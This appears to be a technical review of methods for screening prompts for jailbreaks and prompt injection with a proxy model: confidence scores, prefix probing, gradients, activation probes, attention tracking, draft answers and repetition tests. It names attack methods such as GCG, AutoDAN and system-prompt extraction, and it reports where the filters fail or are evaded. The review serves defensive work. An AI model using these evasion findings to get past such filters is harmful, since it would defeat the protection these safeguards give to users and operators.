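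The temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident response. With three possible tokens, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 73% at temperature 1, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 79%. At temperature 2 the order reverses, with 62% for the first set and 58% for the second. The team chose the temperature using training data.

The added sentence made a bigger difference. On AutoDAN jailbreaks aimed at Vicuna-7B, it raised the AUROC from 0.17 to 0.80. The AUROC was so low without it because the model was usually more confident on the jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. The sentence doesn't seem to have to be about safety, since "Let's think step by step" worked about as well on Llama 2 as explicit safety reminders.

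Across six open models and four groups of jailbreaks, FJD had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99, but its error rates are less encouraging. With Llama-2-7B, it caught 93% of AutoDAN prompts but also flagged 13% of harmless prompts, which would mean about 128,000 false flags on the insurer's million prompts. With Vicuna-7B, it caught 68% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 23% of harmless ones. Replacing the sentence with trained numbers raised Vicuna-7B's AUROC to 0.997 on AutoDAN prompts and to 0.93 on Cipher prompts, which were not used to train those numbers.

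Chen and colleagues tested FJD on "transferable" attacks by writing jailbreaks against Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco and sending them to Llama 3 and ChatGPT-3.5. In each case they read the confidence of the model that received the prompt, which for ChatGPT-3.5 came from its API, so they did not test FJD as a proxy filter.

FJD may not work well on a proxy. The FJD team suggests that jailbreaks lower confidence partly because the model has competing tendencies to comply and refuse. A jailbreak tuned to the serving model may not have that effect on the proxy, which might simply refuse. A model can be very confident in the first token of a firm refusal, and FJD would then pass the prompt. The same problem could affect plain harmful requests. In the five test sets used by Yang and colleagues, FJD's average F1 was only 66 to 77.

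One advantage of a proxy here is that an attacker may not know which model it is. An automated attack with full access to both Vicuna-7B and the detector reduced FJD's AUROC to 0.48, but attacks built the same way against Llama 2 or Guanaco left it at about 0.9 on Vicuna. A builder therefore has good reason to keep the proxy's identity private.

Prefix Probing, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, measures the leaning towards refusal directly. It uses a few short openings that agree to help, such as "I'd be happy to", and a few that refuse, such as "I can't assist". For each opening, the filter computes the average log-probability per token that the model would give it as the start of its answer. It then averages over the refusing openings to get ℓ_ref and over the agreeing ones to get ℓ_agr. The score for a prompt *x* is

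s(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ_agr(x)

If the refusing openings average −1 and the agreeing ones −4, the score is −1 − (−4) = 3. For a harmless prompt, the averages might be −6 and −1, giving a score of −5. The filter flags prompts whose score is above a threshold.

A search picks the openings separately for each model. It starts with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, builds openings one token at a time, and keeps those whose average log-probability differs most between the two groups. The team then removed weak or redundant candidates by hand and kept five openings of each type. For Qwen2.5-72B, the search raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.912 with hand-written openings to 0.915. For Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, the hand-written openings had an AUROC of 0.30. The openings found by the search reached 0.84, though they were strange, and some began with the fragment "Câm".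 The section "Choosing the proxy's family" covers whether openings and thresholds carry over from one model to another.

This table gives average F1 scores over the five test sets for some of the eight models:

| Model | Asked for a verdict | Prefix Probing | FJD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2 | 83.4 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 23.4 |
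| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 36.9 |

Prefix Probing roughly matches the model's own verdict, except on the Qwen3 models, and provides an adjustable score without generating any text. The best guard models in the same study, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B, averaged 85.6. They scored 89 to 90 on WildGuardTest, the set meant to test resistance to jailbreaks, while Prefix Probing scored 81 to 82 on its three best models. Prefix Probing may have benefited slightly from the fact that two of the other sets are versions of Aegis, the dataset that supplied the prompts for the search.

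The method is fast because the software caches the model's intermediate results for the prompt and then only has to process the openings. This added 3 milliseconds with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 30 without the cache. A proxy has no cached results when a prompt arrives, so it must process the whole prompt first. For a prompt of similar length, screening would probably still take no more than about 30 milliseconds in total on the same A100 processors.

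Yang and colleagues moved openings between models but did not test whether one model's scores can protect another. Their results are still more useful for a proxy filter than FJD's, because their labels record whether a request is harmful, not whether any model misbehaved. However, the study gives no false-positive rates and doesn't show how the proxy would react to jailbreaks tuned to a different serving model.

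A high score also reflects what the proxy's developer trained it to refuse. The calculation doesn't use the insurer's policy. Adding the policy to the proxy's system prompt might shift the scores in the right direction, but Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

### What it would take to make the proxy comply

An earlier method, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), uses a model's gradients to score prompts. A gradient records how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on a given text. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but *GradSafe* leaves the weights unchanged.

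One study paired each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computed the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. If the prompt is harmful, making "Sure" more likely means working against the model's safety training. The study's hypothesis was that different harmful prompts would therefore produce similar gradients, at least in some of the weights.

To find those weights, they started with only two harmful and two harmless prompts. They cut the weight matrices of Llama-2-7B-chat into about 2.5 million rows and columns, and averaged the harmful prompts' gradients in each one to get a reference. They then compared each prompt's gradient *a* with the reference *b* by cosine similarity,

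cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They kept the rows and columns where the average similarity for harmful prompts exceeded that for harmless ones by more than 1, which left about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. The score for a new prompt is its average similarity to the reference over these, and the filter flags anything above 0.25.

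The team tested this on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a cautious model might mistake for unsafe. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Method | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, asked for a verdict | 99% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, GradSafe | 95% | 13% |
| Llama Guard | 83% | 15% |
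| GPT-4, asked for a verdict | 97% | 11% |

Llama 2 was very poor at classifying prompts when asked for a verdict, but its gradients separated the same prompts nearly as well as GPT-4's verdicts did. A model's internal signals can therefore be much more accurate than its stated verdict, which is encouraging for the use of small proxies. GradSafe, which uses these gradients, did worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. It caught 67% of the unsafe prompts, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe.

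GradSafe depends on how the model has been trained to respond to harmful prompts. When Xie and colleagues repeated the XSTest experiment with the version of Llama 2 that had not yet had safety training, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 to 0.57. Guessing would score about 0.44 on this set, so that version would provide almost no filtering as a proxy.

GradSafe needs both a forward and a backward pass, and enough memory to hold the gradients. Chen and colleagues timed a batch of harmless prompts at 394 seconds with no detector, 396 with FJD, 405 with GradSafe and 412 with perplexity. Perplexity should have been faster than GradSafe because it needs no backward pass, so differences this small probably depend on how the team implemented each method. In the same paper, FJD had a higher AUROC than GradSafe in all 24 combinations of model and jailbreak group, but the margin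 was sometimes below 0.01 and FJD is the team's own method.

Xie and colleagues scored GradSafe against the labels in the two test sets, without a separate serving model. The figures therefore measure how well Llama 2 works as a filter for unsafe requests, regardless of which model would have answered them. The team could not apply the method to GPT-4 because its gradients are not public. An open proxy would avoid this problem, but they didn't examine whether its gradients could predict GPT-4's behaviour.

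### Training a probe on activations

A probe lets the builder decide what the signal should mean. In its linear form, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer, *w* has one learned weight for each activation, *b* is a learned constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Suppose a model had only two activations, with *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (0.8, 0.5) and *b* = −0.3. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and *p* would be 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 learned parameters.

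The training goes as follows:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0). Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HSF*, used 6,000 of each.
2. Run every prompt through the proxy and save the activations from one layer. Most builders take the last token, whose activations reflect everything before it. Qian and colleagues join together up to the last eight.
3. Compute *p* for each prompt and compare it with the label. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. For *p* = 0.69, this is 0.37 if the prompt is harmful and 1.17 if it is harmless.
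4. Adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the average loss, and repeat until it stops falling on prompts kept out of the training. The proxy's own weights never change.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a larger classifier, a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million weights, on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations for the last token of each prompt. They conclude that the model holds safety information in "linearly separable form", but the experiment doesn't test this claim because a six-layer network is not linear.

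| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5 |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7 |

The 99.1 on WildJailbreak covers only plainly worded prompts, because the team left out all the dataset's jailbreaks. If each test set is evenly split between harmful and harmless prompts, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3% on WildJailbreak and 13% on Aegis 2.0. The BeaverTails result matters less for a prompt filter, because that dataset's labels concern the harmfulness of answers.

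On Aegis 2.0, the probe did about as well as the best guard models. Khatri and colleagues quote 81.9 for WildGuard from earlier work, and Yang and colleagues measured 83.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. But the probe was trained on other prompts from the same dataset. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier from *HSF* on some datasets and tested it on others, its average F1 of 73 to 76 was 8 to 13 points below what the same model scored when asked for a verdict (see "Setting the threshold, testing the filter and keeping it current").

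Khatri and colleagues say that the probe adds almost no overhead, since it runs in under a millisecond, and that it is more than 1,000 times smaller than competing guard models. A guard model with 7 billion weights is only about 560 times larger than the probe, and the comparison is only fair if Llama-3.1-8B is also the serving model. A proxy filter has to run all 8 billion weights to get the activations, so it takes about as much compute as a guard model of that size. The proxy saves compute when the builder wants several checks, because they can share one forward pass. The insurer, for example, could train separate probes for fraud, self-harm and violence.

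None of these studies tested whether a probe on one model can protect another. Khatri and colleagues say they have not validated transfer between models. Qian and colleagues say their filter does not generalise across models, but on a proxy it would read only the proxy's activations. The section "What a filter built on the serving model achieves" covers probes on the serving model.

A probe may detect the harmful text itself or the model's reaction to it, and it is harder to tell which than it is for GradSafe. Qian and colleagues plotted models' activations in two dimensions for 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones of similar length. The two groups separated clearly in three chat models but not in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, which has no safety alignment. This suggests that the separation comes from a reaction learned in safety training. However, a two-dimensional plot discards most of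 the information in the activations, so a trained probe might still have found a difference in WizardLM.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found evidence for the other reading in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. They compressed each model's activations to 20 numbers per prompt and trained separate classifiers for the layers of eight models. These included GPT-J, which never had safety training, and a copy of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed. The classifiers distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, starting in the early layers. Most of the jailbreaks involved role-play or explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, so their text differs from that of ordinary prompts, and a model can represent that difference without safety training.

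A probe probably uses whichever of the two best predicts its labels. If the builder labels prompts according to its own policy, the probe can learn distinctions that the developer never trained the proxy to make when refusing prompts, if those distinctions show up in the activations. The insurer could label requests for help with a false claim as harmful, and label questions about how investigators detect false claims as harmless. Prefix Probing and GradSafe have no comparable way to learn a policy from thousands of examples.

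### Where the proxy's attention goes

Attention Tracker is a detector for prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model is only supposed to process. For the insurer, that material might be a letter a policyholder uploads for the chatbot to summarise. It relies on attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model updates the current one. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, and the weights add up to 1.

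*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) summed the attention weights that each head placed on the original instruction at the last token before the answer begins. Some heads put much of their weight there when the input was normal, but that weight moved to the hidden instruction when the input contained an injection.

To find the heads that show this shift, the team had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injection added. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each head's weight on the instruction, for the normal (N) and injected (A) versions, and kept the heads for which

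(μ_N − 4σ_N) − (μ_A + 4σ_A) > 0

This selects heads whose weights in the two conditions hardly ever overlap. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of the heads passed. The focus score for a new prompt is the average weight that these heads place on the instruction, and a low score means a likely injection. If three heads put 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 of their weight on the instruction, the score is 0.6. If an injection reduces these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15, the score falls to 0.15. Using all the heads instead lowered Llama 3's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82 on one test set.

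Hung and colleagues tested their method on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. The claim that the method works on small models rests mainly on Qwen2-1.5B, which scored 1.00 and 0.98. When the same model was asked whether each prompt was safe, its answers scored 0.52 and 0.49, which is close to chance. Prompt Guard, a trained detector, scored 0.97 and 0.75. The Qwen2-1.5B results are strong for a model of its size, but the paper doesn't report recall at a low false-positive rate, which the insurer would need to know.

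The detector adds almost no computation if the model is already running. A proxy would need one forward pass, which takes little compute at 1.5 billion parameters, and software that exposes the attention weights. Hung and colleagues name the need for internal access as the method's main limitation, because only the developer of a closed model can read its attention. Running the detector on an open proxy is an obvious workaround, but they scored every model on its own attention and did not test a proxy against a separate serving model.

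The test labels record whether the text contains an injection, so the results show that a small model can spot one. In the team's experiments, the types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction. But the focus score measures the proxy's own distraction, so an injection that distracts the serving model but not the proxy would pass the filter.

Attention Tracker also requires a known boundary between the instruction and the material. For an uploaded letter, the insurer can supply its own instruction, such as "Summarise this letter", and check whether the proxy's attention stays on it. An ordinary chat message has no such boundary, because the message is itself the instruction. If a policyholder openly asks for help with a false claim, there is no separate instruction for the proxy's attention to shift away from, so the focus score does not flag the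 request.

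## Letting the proxy answer first and inspecting the result

A filter can also let the proxy answer the prompt and then check that answer, instead of reading the proxy's internal values as the detectors in the previous section do. This takes more computing, but harm is sometimes easier to detect in an answer than in a prompt, as Llama Guard's results on the CodeChameleon attacks showed. A response guard has the same advantage, but it checks the serving model's own answer and must wait until that answer is finished. A small proxy can supply a substitute answer sooner.

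### Drafts from a very small model

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, describe a filter of this kind. The team works mostly at Purdue University and is not the one that studied model substitution. Its filter has three steps:

1. A small model generates *b* draft responses to the prompt. No user sees them, so they don't have to be good.
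2. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, reads the prompt together with each draft and labels the pair safe or unsafe. The filter also counts a refusal by the small model as a sign of harm.
3. The filter flags the prompt if the unsafe share of the drafts exceeds a threshold τ. With ℓᵢ = 1 for an unsafe draft and 0 for a safe one, the rule is (1/*b*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ > τ.

This can only work if prompts that draw harmful answers from the serving model often draw them from the proxy too ("Choosing the proxy's family" explains why jailbreaks carry over between models). To measure how often this happens, the Purdue team used three automated methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, to turn 50 harmful requests into about 30,000 jailbreak prompts. The prompts targeted Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. The team then collected 4.23 million drafts from six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters.

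The share of jailbreaks that worked on both the target and the small model varied widely. It reached 88% for the best pairs on GCG prompts with one draft per prompt. On AutoDAN prompts, the highest figure was 53%, most were below 20%, and prompts written against Phi-3 hardly carried over. Requests about hacking and violence carried over best. Fraud was among the topics with generally lower rates, which is a problem for the insurer.

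The filter can still work when only some of the drafts are harmful. When the team generated 20 drafts per prompt, harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe one. For GCG prompts, the share of unsafe drafts varied widely between 0 and 1, though some prompts produced none. A threshold just above zero can separate most of the two groups even when the small model imitates the target poorly. The section "Choosing the proxy's size" discusses why models this small can be enough.

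The drafts often don't usefully answer the prompt. Given a prompt about automating hate speech, OPT-125M, a model from 2022, rambled about how many times "this thing would try and kill me". This makes it hard to tell what affects the guard's classifications. Llama Guard 2 receives the harmful request again with every draft, so part of the benefit may come from classifying the same request 20 times with different text after it. Pairing each prompt with 20 harmless drafts would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

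### How many unsafe drafts it takes

The main tests used 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15. Three unsafe drafts make exactly 15%, which does not exceed the threshold, so the filter needs four to flag a prompt. Writing the rule as a count is safer, because many programs compute 3 × 0.05 as slightly more than 0.15 and would flag the prompt one draft too early.

Suppose each draft has the same chance *p* of being unsafe, and the drafts are independent of one another. The chance that the filter flags the prompt is then

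Pr(flag) = Σₖ₌₄²⁰ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts out of 20. The table compares this rule with two others the builder might choose:

| Chance that each draft is unsafe | Flagged if 1 draft is unsafe (τ = 0) | Flagged if 4 are unsafe (τ = 0.15) | Flagged if 11 are unsafe (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
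| 10% | 88% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 89% | 1.7% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 41% |

If each draft has a 1% chance of being unsafe for a harmless prompt and a 30% chance for a jailbreak, the four-draft rule separates the two very well. Flagging on a single unsafe draft would block 18% of harmless prompts, and requiring a majority would miss nearly all jailbreaks. In the team's results, lower thresholds also caught more jailbreaks but flagged more harmless prompts, and majority voting caught fewer jailbreaks.

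These percentages are too optimistic because the drafts in the study were not independent. The team generated them by combining random sampling with beam search, using *b* beams. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. The surviving texts tend to share long stretches and differ in a few words, so the guard will often give them the same label. If all 20 drafts were identical, a jailbreak with a 30% chance per draft would be flagged 30% of the time instead of 89%.

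A standard formula shows how quickly agreement between drafts reduces their value. If ρ is the correlation between the labels of two drafts for the same prompt, *b* drafts estimate the prompt's unsafe chance about as precisely as

b / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drafts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9.

The sensitivity tests by Cai and colleagues fit this explanation. Except under the single-draft rule, the number of drafts made little difference to the share of jailbreaks missed or harmless prompts flagged. With independent drafts and a threshold of 0.15, going from 5 drafts to 35 would have raised the chance of flagging a prompt from 83% to 97% if each draft had a 30% chance of counting toward the threshold, and cut it from 41% to 13% if each had a 10% chance. The number of drafts may also have mattered little because, for most prompts, each draft's chance is close to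 0 or 1, in which case even independent drafts would add little. Either way, a builder who copies this design should try five drafts before using 20, and should check whether drafts drawn separately at random work better.

### How much the drafts helped

The team tested only two of the six small models in the filter, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. It compared these filters with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt, and with Llama Guard 2 given the prompt and the target's real answer. Llama Guard 2 does the labelling in every case, so any difference should come from the text it is given. The measure is the failure rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that the filter misses.

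| Average reduction in the failure rate | OPT-125M drafts | SmolLM-135M drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the prompt-only guard | 32.4% | 29.0% |
| Compared with the response guard | 17.4% | 13.9% |

The 32.4% is the average of 57% on GCG prompts and 7.74% on AutoDAN prompts. It leaves out PAIR, the third method in the study. The standard deviation is 32.9%, about as large as the average.

In the comparison with the response guard, the reductions average 17.4% with a standard deviation of 44.65%. They couldn't vary that much if they were all between 0% and 100%, so the drafts must have done worse than the real answers in at least one combination of jailbreak method and target. The paper claims a consistent advantage over the response guard only for Llama 3.

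It also doesn't say whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points. The prompt-only guard missed 28.4% of the AutoDAN prompts written against Llama 3. If the average AutoDAN reduction of 7.74% applied there, the failure rate would fall to 26.2% if the reduction is relative, or to 20.7% if it is in percentage points. The paper's reductions in running time are clearly relative, which slightly favours the relative reading here. A builder needs to know which it is to work out the filter's recall from the headline figures.

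Screening with drafts helped more on GCG prompts than on AutoDAN prompts, but GCG is the less interesting test. Its prompts contain unreadable strings, which a much simpler perplexity filter can catch. In this study, that filter sometimes missed fewer jailbreaks than screening with drafts did, although it also flagged 12% of harmless prompts. AutoDAN prompts are fluent, and on those, screening with drafts did only modestly better than a guard that reads the prompt alone.

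The draft filter and the prompt-only guard each classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, so the comparison between them is at roughly the same false-positive rate. But a 2% rate would give the insurer about 20,000 false flags per million harmless prompts, and the test was easy. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, and were not chosen to include innocent questions on dangerous subjects. If a policyholder asks how investigators recognise a staged accident, the proxy might well write drafts about staging one, and the filter could flag the question.

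Even the 98% accuracy is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches 95% at 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the lower threshold of 0.15. If the appendix is right, the insurer should expect at least 50,000 false flags.

### What the timings measure

The draft filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch a jailbreak, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. The response guard took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than 334 seconds with Qwen1.5, because it had to wait for the target's full answer. The reported 97% saving for Llama 3 comes from avoiding that wait.

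Few commercial chatbots take minutes to answer, so the saving would be much smaller for them. The reported 0.59% delay for harmless prompts probably looks small for the same reason, because one extra second adds 1% to the time of a 100-second answer but 20% to that of a five-second one.

Most of the computing also happens in the guard. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, 64 times as many as OPT-125M, and reads the prompt with all 20 drafts. This takes much less computing than running a 70-billion-parameter target, but no less than running the guard once on the prompt. The comparison with a single guard run matters more to an insurer that buys answers from a supplier.

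### Would it work for a newer serving model?

All three targets date from the first half of 2024. A current model may refuse most of the jailbreaks in the study, and a prompt elaborate enough to jailbreak it might only lead a proxy with 125 million parameters to draft harmless nonsense. The weak results for AutoDAN prompts written against Phi-3 suggest that this could happen, and it needs testing with recent serving models.

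Two features of the experiment are more encouraging for a builder who doesn't know the serving model. The team used the same drafts, guard and threshold for all three targets, so the filter needed no information about them. Every jailbreak also started from one of the 50 harmful requests, and the paper doesn't state that it had to have worked on the target. The failure rates therefore seem to measure how well the filter recognises harmful requests, which stay harmful after a supplier swaps its model.

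Cai and colleagues argue that attackers who adapt to the filter would find it difficult to evade because the draft and target models differ, but they report no test of this claim.

### Asking the proxy to repeat the prompt

A filter can learn something from the proxy's output even if the proxy never tries to answer. In *Proxy Barrier*, Ribeiro, Brito and colleagues (2025) instruct the proxy to repeat the user's text word for word. Software then compares the copy with the original and passes the prompt to the serving model only if they match. The idea is that text capable of overriding the serving model's instructions will probably override the instruction to repeat as well. In a conversation, the proxy gets the whole history.

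The comparison uses a measure called ROUGE-L. If the prompt has *n* words, the copy has *m* words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has length *L*, the score is

F = 2L / (n + m)

and the filter requires at least 0.95. One wrong word in a 40-word message gives 2 × 39 / 80 = 0.975, which passes. One wrong word in a 10-word message gives 0.90, which the filter blocks. It also blocks a harmless question if the proxy answers it instead of copying it.

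The score shows whether the text disrupted the proxy's task but doesn't directly measure harm. A plain request for help with a false claim is easy to copy, so it would pass unless the proxy refused to repeat it. The insurer would still need another filter for such requests.

Most of the experiments concern attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The team ran 1,000 combinations of system prompt and attack, at first with the same model as both proxy and protected model. It also tried "defensive prompting", which adds warnings and refusal instructions to the system prompt. The last four columns show how often the exact system prompt leaked:

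| Model | Harmless prompts blocked | No defence | Proxy Barrier only | Defensive prompting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 84.7% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.8% | 31.7% | 11.4% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2% | 34.1% | 7.7% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 405B | 19.0% | 32.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 1B model blocked nearly every prompt because it was bad at copying them. GPT-4 copied every prompt accurately, including the attacks, so it gave no protection.

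The paper's headline figure, "up to 98.8% defense effectiveness", is the relative fall from 32.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3 405B with both defensive prompting and the proxy. Defensive prompting alone achieved a 96% fall, and the proxy alone achieved 68%. By the same formula, GPT-4 would score 98.7% with a proxy that blocked nothing, although the paper lists 0%. The 68% is the relevant figure for the insurer because it can't edit its supplier's system prompt, but that figure measures leaked instructions rather than harmful answers.

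At a false-positive rate of 19%, the filter would block about 190,000 of the insurer's million prompts. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 50 synthetic conversations of up to 20 turns and found no false positives at any length. They suggest that the conversation history helps the proxy interpret unusual requests, but that can't explain why there were no false positives after just one turn. The difference more likely comes from the prompts, because the 1,000 single prompts came from a dataset of written tasks, and a model may start on a task instead of copying it. With only 50 conversations tested, the true rate for conversations could still be about 6%.

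### Pairing the repeater with another model

The team then used Llama 3 405B as the proxy for other models. Exact leaks fell from 23% to zero for GPT-4 and from 21% to zero for Gemini 2 Flash. For Llama 3 70B, leaks were about 15%, roughly double the rate when it acted as its own proxy. The 1B and 8B models also leaked more. The team concludes that a repeater protects only models at least as capable as itself.

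That rule rests on one proxy and five protected models. If it holds, it is a problem for anyone who doesn't know the serving model, because a supplier that switches to whichever model is cheapest may pick one less capable than the proxy, and the filter would get worse without any visible sign. A smaller proxy would reduce this risk, but in the Llama 3 series the smaller models blocked far more harmless prompts. Results outside that series were erratic. With Qwen3-235B as both proxy and protected model, leaks rose from 38% to 58%. Blocking prompts should not make a model leak more, so something else may have differed between the two runs.

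The paper also includes a jailbreak test with 280 prompts. Without a filter, 122 of them drew harmful answers from GPT-4 and 140 from Gemini 2 Flash. With Llama 3 405B as the repeater, those numbers fell to 1 and 2. With Meta's Prompt Guard 2, 3 prompts still succeeded on each model, and its 86-million-parameter version is about 4,700 times smaller than the repeater. The study doesn't report a false-positive rate for Prompt Guard 2, so we can't tell which filter is better, but the repeater would need a much lower rate to justify its extra compute. It has to repeat the entire input, whereas a judge can answer in one word.

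Fine-tuning made a small repeater much more usable. The team trained Llama 3 8B to copy 700 harmless inputs faithfully and to obey 400 attacks, so that attacks would reliably spoil the copy. For testing, the team wrote 100 prompts designed to get past the filter and expanded them to 800 with variations generated by GPT-4. On this set, there were 152 breaches without a filter, 15 with the untuned model and 1 with the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also cut the false-positive rate from 45.8% to 24.5%. But the paper's appendix lists as training examples the same types of prompt that the main text describes as test prompts, so the filter may do worse on new attacks. Blocking a quarter of harmless prompts would also be unacceptable for the insurer.

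*DataSentinel* (2025) uses a shorter version of the repetition test to find instructions hidden in material such as an uploaded letter. The filter generates a random key, seven characters long in the experiments, and tells a separate proxy model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the filter treats the material as contaminated. The proxy has to repeat only the key, however long the letter is, and there is no similarity threshold to set. Like Proxy Barrier, the filter detects text that disrupts the proxy's task, so a harmful letter that doesn't disrupt it would pass.

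### Altering the prompt to see whether the model refuses

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that a small disturbance to a successful jailbreak often makes the model refuse, while a harmless prompt rarely gets a refusal however it is disturbed. Their basic method needs the serving model's weights. It changes some of the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer, tries different changes up to a fixed limit, and flags the prompt if any of them produces a refusal. On three open models, this caught between 52% and 100% of successful jailbreaks, depending on the model and jailbreak method, and flagged at most 2% of harmless prompts.

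For a serving model available only through an API, the team does the search on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for it. Software converts the altered numbers back into the nearest words and puts those words into the original prompt. It then sends the altered prompt to the serving model and flags the original if the serving model refuses. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks caught with one altered prompt and with many:

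| Serving model | Jailbreak set | One altered prompt | Many altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | PAIR | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 18% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PAIR | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 22% | 76% |

This is only partly a proxy filter, because the surrogate generates the changes but the verdict depends on whether the serving model refuses. The insurer could use it without knowing which model the chatbot runs on. If a supplier swapped the model, the verdicts would automatically come from the new one, although the surrogate's changes might work less well on it. None of the other filters described so far tests the model currently in service.

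This method sends extra traffic to that model. A harmless prompt normally triggers no refusal, so the filter has to try every altered version before passing it, and the insurer pays for each answer and discards it. The altered prompts also reach the chatbot before the filter decides whether to block the original, which defeats part of the purpose of screening.

Lin and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the version that uses a surrogate, and the low rates on open models may not apply to it. Each additional attempt adds a chance of a false flag, as it does with a rule that flags a prompt after one unsafe draft. If each altered version of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of being refused, a filter that tried 20 versions would flag about 18% of harmless prompts.

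## What a filter built on the serving model achieves

A developer that runs its own model can build a filter from computations the model already performs. The insurer has no such access, but it needs to know how well these filters work because they are the benchmark for a proxy filter. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and Google, which tested filters on their own models.

### Reusing the model's own computation

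Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of answering. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper filters. They trained the filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The filters read only the prompt, as the insurer's filter would.

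The cheapest is a linear probe on the serving model's activations, of the kind described in "Reading the proxy's internal signals". Harmful text may be a tiny part of a long prompt, so the team also tried scoring every token separately and keeping a running average:

EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the score of token *t*. The prompt's score is the highest value that this average reaches. In a 100-token prompt where four tokens in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the running average peaks at 0.84, while a plain average would be 0.036.

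The other kind of filter adds a second copy of the serving model's final layer. This copy receives the same activations as the original, but the team retrained it to complete a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The original layer still produces the answers, so the filter doesn't change what users read.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned separate classifiers from four smaller models on the same prompts. The test set had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers, people who try to break a system's defences. Many of its harmless prompts were borderline. The team scored each filter by its average recall at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives low rates more weight than an ordinary AUROC does.

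| Filter on the serving model | Added compute | Comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained final layer | about 4% | 25% of the serving model's compute |
| Probe with running average | about 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
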